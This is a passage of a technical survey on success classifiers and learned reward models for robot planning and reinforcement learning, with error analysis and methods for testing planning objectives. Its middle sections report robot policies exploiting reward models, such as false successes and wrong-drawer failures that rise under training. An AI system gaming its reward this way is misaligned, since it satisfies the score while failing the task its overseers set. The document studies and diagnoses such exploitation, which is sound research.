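Accuracy figures can also be misleading. With 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a network that labels everything a failure is 83% accurate. Even a low error rate can be a problem, because the classifier judges many frames in each attempt. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unsuccessful frames at random, about 63% of failed 100-frame attempts would contain at least one false success. Real mistakes probably cluster around near misses rather than occurring at random, and a robot attempting the task spends much of its time near success.

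One false detection of success can decide the whole attempt. *LAMP* ends the attempt as soon as the output exceeds the threshold, and *WoVR+* keeps the reward switched on after the first detection. Both rules stop a robot from losing credit if its arm hides the object after a correct detection, but they also make a momentary error permanent.

### No direction far from the goal

A yes-or-no score helps a planner only when some of its candidate plans reach the goal set. Suppose a cup has to move 40 cm and the planner looks only far enough ahead to move it 10 cm. All 200 candidates score 0, so CEM keeps an arbitrary ten, and the next round is no better directed than the first. *LS3* notes this limitation, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such rewards as extremely sparse and inefficient for learning.

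Removing the threshold doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.001 for a cup 30 cm from its target and 0.0001 for one 40 cm away. Swapping the two outputs would hardly change the training loss, since both are correct rejections with a loss of 0.001 or less. Nothing in the training makes the closer cup score higher. Some systems take the logarithm of the output, which turns these two numbers into −6.9 and −9.2. That difference is large enough to guide a search, but the classifier may have ranked the cups in the wrong order.

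According to the survey, the usual remedy is to use the distance to a goal in an embedding as the reward. A planner can also combine a distance with a classifier, as Tian and colleagues did by adding a classifier term to pixel error. The distance then has to lead the robot close to the goal, where the classifier can take over. But if the distance is measured to a single goal image, it again favours one position of the plate and one pose of the arm, which is part of the problem the classifier was supposed to remove.

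A misleading distance can also hurt learning. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) added a distance to a yes-or-no reward on two manipulation tasks. The distance made little difference when a robot had to put a ring on a peg, but it hurt learning considerably when the robot had to put a key in a keyhole. Far from the goal, reducing the distance led the robot into a position from which small changes no longer helped. The paper's method keeps the yes-or-no reward and starts the robot close to the goal, then moves the starting points outwards, much like the curriculum of Mylonas and Spyropoulos.

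*LS3* keeps the classifier and adds a value function, a network that estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from a given state. If two plans both end short of the goal, the classifier gives each a 0, but the value function can give a higher score to the one that ends closer to success. A value function suits a classifier better than a distance to a goal image does, because it is trained on the classifier's definition of success and needs no goal image. It does need data in which the robot reaches the goal, and gaps in the recordings affect its estimates as they do the learned distances discussed earlier.

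### One classifier per task in current practice

Robots that learn by reinforcement now use success classifiers routinely. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) published *SERL*, a software package for training real arms in which the reward can be the logarithm of a classifier's output. They used classifiers for fitting a cable into a clip and for moving an object between two bins. For inserting a component into a circuit board, they computed the reward from the gripper's position. The gripper holds the component rigidly, so the gripper's position shows whether the component is in place. Tasks with a measurement like this don't need a trained classifier.

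The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. The cable task took 31 minutes of training. The bin task took 105 minutes because the robot also learned a second policy for moving the object back, and that policy needed its own definition of success.

A later system, HIL-SERL, uses classifiers for more difficult work, including assembling a computer motherboard and a shelf. For each task, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, typically steered the robot by hand for about five minutes to collect 200 success images and 1,000 failure images. They then added examples that the classifier had got wrong or was likely to get wrong. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 99% across tasks.

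They also chose the classifier's cameras separately for each task. The classifier used two cameras on the robot's wrist for inserting a memory card and a single side camera for plugging in a USB cable. One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, had no classifier, and a person judged the result at the end of each attempt.

These robots cope with the lack of guidance differently from a planner. The researchers give the learning algorithm 20 to 30 human demonstrations and correct the robot during training. Half of the data in each training step comes from the demonstrations and corrections, so the algorithm has successful examples before the robot succeeds by itself. Luo, Xu and colleagues found this simpler than designing a reward that measures progress. After an hour and a half of training, the robot inserted the memory card every time, whereas a policy that only imitated people succeeded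 29% of the time. The result depends on the demonstrations and corrections as well as the classifier. A planner that searches from scratch at every step cannot use this human data directly, although the data could help train a value function for it.

*PAKT* uses the same method, with a frozen classifier for each task and a reward of 1 whenever its output exceeds 0.85. Johannsmeier and Narang keep the classifiers separate because a successful result looks very different from one assembly task to the next. Their robot succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on four tasks. With the same kind of reward, their rerun of HIL-SERL succeeded in 88% of trials on the memory card and 85% on a busbar, a metal part that carries electrical power. Replacing only the software that turns the policy's commands into motion raised these figures to 99% and 98%, so the classifier was not the main obstacle on those two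 tasks.

Precise assembly therefore currently relies on far more than the five pictures per goal used in the 2018 experiments. A factory robot repeats one task thousands of times, so a few minutes of labelling adds little work, and the classifier has to distinguish a seated part from one that is a millimetre too high. A household robot that gets a new request every hour would benefit more from learning goals from a few examples, but none of these assembly systems tests that.

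*WoVR+* comes closest to visual planning, because it trains its policy inside a world model and the classifier has to judge predicted images. The classifier receives only the current images from a head camera and a camera on each wrist, so it cannot assess how the robot reached that scene. Each classifier is also specific to one task or to one stage of packing a phone. *LAMP* uses the same classifier and threshold to reward its robot hand in training and to label successes in the final evaluation, so a scene wrongly rewarded in training would also count as a success in the results.

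## How optimisation exploits a classifier or reward model

A success classifier can be very accurate on test images and still lead a planner to choose plans that fail. Test accuracy measures how often the classifier is right about collected images. But a planner searches thousands of plans for the highest scores, and a failed plan that the classifier wrongly accepts can score as high as a real success.

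### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 candidate plans, of which only 10 would succeed. The classifier accepts all 10, along with 1% of the 9,990 failures, or about 100 plans. It classifies about 99% of the plans correctly, but only 10 of the roughly 110 it accepts would succeed. If the accepted plans all score about the same, the planner will choose a failure about ten times out of eleven.

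If half of the candidates succeeded, the same classifier would accept 5,000 successes and 50 failures, so 99% of the accepted plans would be good. An accepted plan is therefore less trustworthy when good plans are rare among the candidates, as they are on difficult tasks.

For 90% of the accepted plans to succeed in the first case, the classifier could accept only about one of the 9,990 failures, an error rate of roughly 0.01%. An ordinary test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. A classifier with ten times that error rate would still have more than a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 failure images, but only half of the plans it accepted would succeed.

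CEM can also raise the share of false successes, because it samples new candidates near the best ones so far. In the example, most of the accepted plans are failures, so most new candidates will resemble a failure that the classifier accepts. If the classifier makes the same mistake on similar images, it will accept far more than 1% of the new failures.

Another problem is that the classifier learned from photographs, but the planner gives it predicted images, which may be blurred or show half an object. Its accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on these images. If the prediction model wrongly shows a plan succeeding, even a perfect classifier would accept it.

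Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness even when the classifier judges only real images. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The learning algorithm found a peculiar arm movement unlike any failure in the classifier's training data. The classifier gave it a success probability of 1.0, although the robot had not solved the task. The simulated rope task from 2018 produced similar false successes.

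### Using the robot's own attempts as failures

Someone could try to collect failures of every kind in advance, but they would have to cover every scene the robot might reach. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, take the failures from the robot's own attempts instead. Their method, VICE, works in a loop:

1. The user supplies examples of success and no examples of failure.
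2. The robot practises, with the classifier's output as its reward.
3. The training program labels the states the robot has visited as failures and trains the classifier to tell them apart from the user's examples.
4. The robot practises again with the updated classifier.

If the robot finds an arm pose that fools the classifier, that pose becomes a training example of failure and soon stops earning a reward. The drawback is that the program also labels the robot's real successes as failures. With equal numbers of examples from the user and the robot, and leaving out the actions that VICE also takes into account, an ideal classifier would output:

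D(s) = p_user(s) / ( p_user(s) + p_robot(s) )

Here p_user(s) is how often state s occurs among the user's examples, and p_robot(s) is how often it occurs among the states the robot visits. A successful state that makes up 2% of both groups gets a score of 0.5. A deceptive pose that makes up 2% of the robot's states and never occurs in the user's examples gets 0. Real successes therefore still score higher than deceptive poses, even with the wrong labels.

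In simulated tests, VICE brought the robot closer to its goal than a classifier trained once in advance did. The average final distance with VICE was 0.09 versus 0.25 on a pushing task, and 0.64 versus 2.71 for a four-legged robot.

The argument for VICE assumes that the user's examples cover the range of possible successes. If there are only a few examples, the network can memorise them and reject every new success the robot achieves. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that VICE usually needs around 50,000 examples when it works from images. It also needs millions of steps of practice, which is impractical on a real robot.

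### Asking a person about the most convincing scenes

Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements. Their version of VICE reuses stored experience, so it needs much less practice. It also asks a person, at fixed intervals, whether one particular image shows a success. The program chooses the image that the classifier rates highest among those the robot has seen since the last question:

k = the t that maximises log p(success | sₜ), over all t since the last query

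A more common rule in machine learning is to ask about the images the classifier is least sure of, those with outputs near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. Asking about uncertain images improves overall accuracy, but exploitation comes from failures with high scores, which their rule is designed to find. If the person confirms that an image shows a success, it is added to the user's examples. Otherwise nothing more is needed, because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure.

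They also smoothed the classifier's output by training it on blends of two images. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. The output then rises more gradually, which gives the learning algorithm more guidance than a sudden jump from 0 to 1. In simulation, blending greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug.

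The main experiments used a real robot arm whose only input was camera images. For each task, the researchers supplied 80 pictures of successful outcomes. The robot then practised for about 90 minutes with the mug, four hours with the cloth and three hours with the book. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
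|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book into an empty slot | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed on every task, and the combined method always succeeded. The ranking of the two middle methods is less certain because both varied a lot between training runs in simulation. In the book task, the shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one.

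Singh and colleagues acknowledge that about 50 questions per task is still a burden, and that nothing learned on one task helps with the next. A planner could use the same rule by executing its highest-scoring plans and asking a person about the results. But each exploit would lead to a failed attempt, and the person would be labelling real images, which would not directly correct mistakes about predicted ones.

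### General reward models

A visual reward model is a general network that takes a video and a written instruction and scores how well the robot did. It is meant to avoid needing a new classifier for every task. Two such models came out in 2026, both built by training an existing vision-language model on robot recordings.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) draws on Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. Almost all of them are successful, so the main difficulty was finding failures. *RoboReward* turns successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction, or by cutting the video off early. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress if it is to clean the pot. With added recordings of real robot attempts that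 people had scored, the dataset has 45,072 training examples with scores from 1 to 5.

On 2,831 test videos with labels checked by people, the larger model's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, slightly better than the best general model tested, GPT-5 mini (0.691). Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

Lee and colleagues then used the model as the reward for a real arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person giving the rewards, success reached 75% with the monkey and 90% with the drawer. In separate simulations, reward models with lower test errors led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective guide to how well a robot will learn.

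Robometer uses more data, including failures that nobody has scored. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, with three losses:

total loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The progress loss trains the model to output t/T for frame t of a successful video with T frames. This fraction doesn't measure progress in a failed attempt, which may advance and then slip back. The preference loss therefore trains the model to pick the better of two videos, such as a success over a failure or a normal video over one that runs partly backwards. In other pairs, the videos show different tasks and the model must pick the one that matches the instruction. The success loss trains the model to output the probability that the task is complete.

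In a real-world test, a robot had to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. With Robometer as its reward model, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They also briefly tested reinforcement learning with DreamZero, a network that predicts both video and actions, and found that using Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%.

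### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

Robometer has a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) studied how this weakness shows up in training. Its experiments fine-tuned robot policies with reinforcement learning, so they do not test a planner.

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. They measured this using simulator data that the reward model did not receive.

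The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with either a learned score or the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward. The table shows the change in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts. The first and last rows are averages of five runs, and the others are averages of three.

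| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs trained with Robometer, and by 9.2 points more than with the true reward (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0), although the training would seem to have worked if only the success rate were measured. Because the task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

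The effect carried over to a real arm, on which the researchers ran the policies without further training. Each figure below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The small difference in success between the two fine-tuned policies could easily be chance. The difference in wrong-object failures is less likely to be chance, because each of the three Robometer policies had more of them than any of the three policies trained with the true reward.

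### How a good separation score hides the problem

A common test of a reward model measures how often it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A result of 1 means always, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's result was 0.850, which looks good, but it fell to 0.539 when the only failures included were those involving the wrong object.

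The overall score is a weighted average:

overall separation = λ · (successes vs wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · (successes vs other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times, 72 of them on the wrong drawer, so λ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with a score of 0.914, but scored 0.539 on wrong-object failures. Its overall score is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall score would still have been about 0.76.

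Luo and colleagues also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, almost all the scores fell close to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average than those that had opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). Robometer's scores evidently depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. Its training may be partly responsible, because many of its wrong-task videos probably differ from the instruction in more than the object, so the model can reject them without identifying the right object. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

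### What training makes more frequent

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. In that case, a formula gives the best possible result of training:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp( r / β )

Here r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Attempts with high rewards become more common at the expense of those with low rewards. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, the rule for a whole group of attempts is simple:

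a group becomes more frequent if its mean reward > the mean reward of all attempts

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61, while the mean over all attempts was 0.32. Both groups scored far above that mean, so the formula predicts that both will become more common. Wrong-drawer attempts can increase even if they score no higher than successes, as long as they score above the many attempts in which the robot achieved almost nothing.

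A simplified calculation uses β = 0.5 and gives every attempt the mean score of its group, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 47%.

Luo and colleagues used a formula to calculate the effects of training from the individual scores and the reward gain that training achieved. It gave increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula got the direction of both changes right but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures. It accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs, while fine-tuning can also produce new behaviour.

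### Predictions made before training

The researchers tested the explanation on another simulated task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of wrong stacks and correct stacks, rather than between those of wrong stacks and all attempts.

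With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the target was. With a blue decoy, the score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked. Training on both decoys together should therefore favour the target's position, even when that was the first position.

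| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two safe arrangements, which would normally look like good evidence for the reward model. One of these differed from the failed arrangement only in that the two cubes had swapped places, so testing only that arrangement would not have revealed the problem.

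The same comparison works as a check before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the videos. Its predictions agreed with the results in all nine studies that fine-tuned the full policy, although the researchers made two of those predictions after training. The warning was even clearer on the real arm's videos than in simulation. Before fine-tuning, wrong-object failures on those videos scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

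The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. An earlier check cannot catch a new kind of failure that training leads to, such as pushing the whole cabinet so that the drawer looks open.

### Repairing the reward in a simulator

In a wrong-object failure, the robot gets its score by moving something the instruction does not mention. To remove that part of the score, Luo and colleagues restore the simulator after each attempt to the moment of each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. They put every unnamed object back where it started, render the frame again and give Robometer the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the robot appears to have achieved little.

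This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, much as training on the true reward did. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2% before the repair, and succeeded about as often.

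Simpler repairs did not work. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm was too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with that rule reduced successes to 25.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator that can reset individual objects and a list of the objects that the instruction names. Objects in a camera recording of a real kitchen can't be reset this way. The repair also hides side effects. If the robot opens the correct drawer and also pulls out the upper one, the new frames show only the correct drawer open. Discouraging the robot from moving other objects would require a separate term in the reward.

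### What carries over to a planner

A planner also favours high scores, usually more strongly than policy training does, though it doesn't change a policy's weights. It picks the best candidate or samples again near the top few, so the highest scores that good and bad plans reach matter more than their averages. Suppose every successful plan scores 0.65, while wrong-object plans score 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability. The successful plans have a higher average, 0.65 against 0.6. Yet if a planner considers ten plans of each kind, at least one wrong-object plan will almost certainly score 0.9 and be chosen. A check that compares only averages could therefore miss this problem.

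Data from a second drawer study suggest this worry is realistic. Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 attempts by policies at different stages of training, of which 30% were successes and 17% were wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores and 156 of the top 256. A search that kept those 256 and sampled near them would mostly explore ways to open the wrong drawer.

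Another of their experiments is closer to planning. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of the random numbers from which the policy generates its actions. The robot therefore learned no new behaviour, and the selector could only choose among existing options, as a planner chooses among the plans it samples. Wrong-object failures increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer. In one, they rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and the mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. A selector trained with the true reward achieved 54 successes from the same 24 sequences, so good choices were available. Across two tasks and two reward models, the effect appeared in 11 of 20 such runs.

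The comparison is limited because the selector learned from many real outcomes in the simulator, whereas a planner scores a single prediction for each candidate. Errors in those predictions could make exploitation worse. The mix of candidates also differs, since the drawer policy had learned from demonstrations and opened a drawer fairly often, while most random arm movements open none. If a random pull is more likely to catch the partly open upper drawer than the closed middle one, plans that open the wrong drawer could greatly outnumber correct ones, as the false successes did among the 10,000 plans.

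Re-rendering would work directly for a planner whose predictive model is a simulator. A planner that predicts images would have to edit the unnamed objects back into their original places. An embedding has no separate entry for each object that could be reset.

A narrower success classifier may be more practical. In the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts and used it as the only reward. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But some of the training examples came from policies already optimised against learned rewards, so they included the kind of behaviour that such rewards encourage. Someone setting up a planner for a new task would first have to collect comparable failures, for instance by running the planner and labelling its highest-scoring plans.

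## Testing an objective before relying on it

A planning objective can be tested by scoring attempts whose results are known, much as a reward model is checked for wrong-object failures. This requires either a simulator that can return to a saved state, or a robot and someone to reset the scene. It makes sense to check how the objective ranks a fixed set of plans before replacing any part of the system.

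### Comparing the cost's ranking with the true one

1. Choose a start and a goal, and save the simulator's state.
2. Sample a set of candidate plans and compute the planning cost of each.
3. Execute every plan from the saved state and measure how far the result is from what the task requires.
4. Compare the two orderings, then repeat with other starts and goals.

Suppose five plans leave a cup 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mm from its target, and the cost ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, where 1 is the cheapest. If d is the difference between a plan's true rank and its cost rank, and n is the number of plans, the rank correlation is:

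1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / ( n(n² − 1) ) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

That looks good, but the planner executes the plan ranked 1, which leaves the cup 20 mm from the target. The best plan would have left it 10 mm away. Selection regret measures this loss:

selection regret = true distance of the chosen plan − true distance of the best plan

The regret here is 10 mm, which is harmless if the task tolerates an error of 25 mm but turns a success into a failure if it tolerates only 15 mm. If the cost ranks were 1, 2, 5, 4 and 3, the correlation would be only 0.6, but the regret would be zero. The correlation is still worth computing because CEM uses the ranking of many plans to decide where to sample next.

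*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) separates the regret caused by the predictions from the regret caused by the cost, by also computing the cost from images of the real outcomes. Suppose the planner chooses a plan that ends 40 mm from the target, when the best available plan ends 10 mm away. With the cost computed from the real outcomes, it would have chosen a plan that ends 20 mm away. The total regret is 30 mm, of which 20 mm comes from the predictions and 10 mm from the cost. The prediction part can be negative if a prediction error happens to cancel a fault in the cost.

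They applied this to 128 candidates from the last round of CEM, using LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on five simulated tasks. A choice counted as wrong if it was worse than the best candidate by more than a quarter of the task's tolerance. Depending on the model and task, prediction errors explained a wrong choice in 28% to 94% of starting states, and the cost function explained one in at most 20%.

The small regret here does not show that embedding distance, which did badly in TwoRoom, is a reliable objective. The cost had already guided the search that produced these candidates, and regret compares only the plans in the set. If the cost has guided the search to the wrong side of a wall, every candidate is about equally bad and the regret is small. The set should therefore also contain random plans and at least one plan known to succeed, such as a recorded demonstration.

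Test results also depend on which goals are chosen. Researchers often set the difficulty by the number of recorded steps between start and goal, but a robot can travel far in 50 steps or barely move. When You et al. grouped their TwoRoom tests by true distance instead, the success rate with embedding distance fell from 99.8% for the nearest fifth of the goals to 7.6% for the farthest fifth.

Prediction error is a poor substitute for a ranking test. Lu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel further on the cube task and reduced its prediction error by 23%. This changed 80% of the planner's choices, but 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest made no difference. An error that raises every plan's cost by the same amount, or multiplies all the costs by the same factor, cannot change which plan is cheapest. They therefore measure what is left after the best such adjustment:

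remaining error = √(1 − r²)

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the costs of the predicted and real outcomes, provided it is positive. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, a drop in this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with better choices, compared with 0.61 for a drop in prediction error.

### Agreement on random plans and as the search narrows

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* proposes two measures of how well the planning cost ranks plans. Plan-Real Spearman is the rank correlation between planning cost and true cost over 64 random plans, averaged over 30 start-goal pairs. CEM-stage Spearman is the same correlation measured at the start of a CEM search, halfway through, and among the final 30 candidates.

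The paper compares versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T after one pass through the training data. Two of the versions are also trained to recover the action from two consecutive embeddings. One of those two is also trained to predict the demonstrator's next action from the embeddings of the current image and a later one.

| Version | Start of search | Halfway | Final 30 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
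| No regularizer (collapsed) | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 2.0% |
| Standard LeWorldModel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| With both extra tasks | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

In every working version, agreement starts out reasonable and falls to about zero. As the search narrows, the remaining plans become more alike, so the true differences between them shrink, while the errors in the cost need not shrink with them. The paper derives a condition for a correct ranking. Suppose the embedding distance between a real outcome and the goal is always between μ and L times the true distance, and prediction errors change it by at most ε. The cost is then certain to rank plan i ahead of a worse plan j if:

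μ · (true distance of j) > L · (true distance of i) + 2ε

With μ = 1, L = 1.2 and ε = 2, the right-hand side is 16 for a plan that ends 10 units from the goal. The cost is guaranteed to be lower for that plan than for one that ends 50 units away, but it could be higher than for one that ends 14 units away. Many pairs of random plans differ enough in distance to guarantee a correct ranking, but most pairs of final candidates do not.

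*D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness. Among the few remaining candidate plans, the one predicted to end closest to the goal can turn out worse than another. To measure how unstable the final choice is, Min and colleagues took 300 late candidates and compared the 30 that were best by LeWorldModel's predictions with the 30 that were best by real outcomes. Depending on the task, the two groups had 2.6 to 4.1 plans in common, while two random groups of 30 would be expected to share 3.

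Averaging the standardized costs from several separately trained models can help when plans score almost equally, because some of the models' errors cancel. Lu and colleagues raised success on Push-T from 89.6% to 92.0% by using three copies of LeWorldModel and penalizing disagreement among them. One copy with three times as many samples reached only 89.3%. Averaging cannot remove a fault that all the copies share, such as a misleading distance.

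Poor agreement at the end of a search is sometimes harmless. If all 30 remaining plans would succeed, any of them will do, and the most successful version in the table had a final correlation of −0.01. Comparing regret with the task's tolerance shows whether the mistakes matter. Agreement on random plans is not enough to predict success either. The two versions with extra training tasks had almost the same Plan-Real Spearman (0.420 and 0.412), but their success rates differed by 29 points.

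The true cost also has to match the definition of success. For Push-T, the paper uses the plain distance over seven numbers from the simulator, including the pusher's velocity, which is not part of the success rule. The block's angle is in radians, so turning it 20 degrees too far, enough to fail the task, counts only as much as a position error of 0.35 units, while the tolerance for position is 20 units. A planning cost could therefore agree well with this cost while almost ignoring the block's orientation.

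On the cube task, most random plans never touch the cube, so many of them tie. In some sets, 63 of the 64 plans had exactly the same outcome, so the correlation depended on a single plan. When all 64 tie, the correlation is undefined. The paper therefore reports no correlation for this task. Adding plans that touch the object would make the test more useful, but ties do not fully explain low correlations. For four models, Min and colleagues found that the correlation stayed near zero even at 155 starts from which all 300 plans ended differently.

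A simpler test uses recordings instead of a simulator. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compares the demonstrator's next actions at a point in a successful demonstration with 100 random action sequences. The objective passes if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the demonstrator's. With five predicted steps, it passed for goals up to five or ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, while complete tasks took 16 to 53 steps. On 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, it passed for goals at most five steps ahead. Failing this test is a clear warning, but passing is weak evidence that the objective can distinguish between two good plans, because random movements are easy to beat.

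### Finding the part that failed

If the planner still fails, the next step is to replace its parts with perfect substitutes, one at a time. The simulator replaces the predictor first, while the objective and search stay the same. If success rises sharply, the predictor was the problem. If not, the true distance to the goal replaces the objective. If the planner now succeeds, the objective was the problem. If it still fails, the most likely cause is the search or the planning horizon.

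In tests by You and colleagues, planning with embedding distance still did poorly in TwoRoom when the simulator replaced the learned predictor, so the predictor was not the main problem there. On the cube and Push-T tasks, both a better predictor and a better cost helped. *IMWM* (2026) also reports that using the true dynamics barely improved planning and made it worse on one task, and it attributes the remaining failures to the search. But that test kept the same cost, which may have steered the search toward bad plans.

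Alrasheed and colleagues replaced both the learned model and the embedding distance on 16 simulated arm tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead, using the simulator to predict outcomes and the true distances of the hand and objects from their goal positions to score them. It succeeded 92% of the time when the goal was five steps away, but only 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned model with its embedding distance reached 40% at 20 steps, so improving the predictor or the encoder would have gained almost nothing at that distance. Like an embedding distance, the true distance penalizes necessary detours.

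For distant goals, the learned model succeeded in 23% of trials without replanning and 30% with it. Predicting all the way to the goal raised this to 47%, and intermediate goals from a demonstration raised it to 76%. Supplying a nearby goal is therefore an easy way to test whether the problem is that the goal is too far away.

The search needs a separate test, which replaces it with another search that uses the same model, cost function and number of predictions. If failures drop, the percentage reduction is a lower bound on the share of failures due to the original search. Yin and colleagues ran this test with three published models on three tasks. Over 1,188 trials, failures fell from 135 to 61, so the search accounted for at least 55% of the original failures (at least 38% at 95% confidence). The reduction was 74% on the two navigation tasks and 34% on Push-T.

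Two of the three models take actions in groups of five. The standard cross-entropy method (CEM) draws the five independently, so they largely cancel, and the average of a group has a standard deviation of 0.45. In the Push-T training data, that standard deviation is 0.89 because people tend to keep moving in one direction. CEM therefore rarely sampled the sustained movements that the task needs. Drawing one random action and repeating it for all five steps fixed this.

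On the wall task, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while switching to a newer predictor removed 2. Someone who compared only the predictors could easily misjudge what was limiting the robot.

Failures are also worth examining for what they have in common. With the standard search, one model failed 34 times on Push-T, and in 18 of these the block was in place but the pusher was not. The new search reduced such cases to 5 and left the number of other failures at 16. The whole improvement therefore came from the pusher's final position, which would not matter to someone who only wanted the block moved.

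### Scoring a step that the robot never reaches

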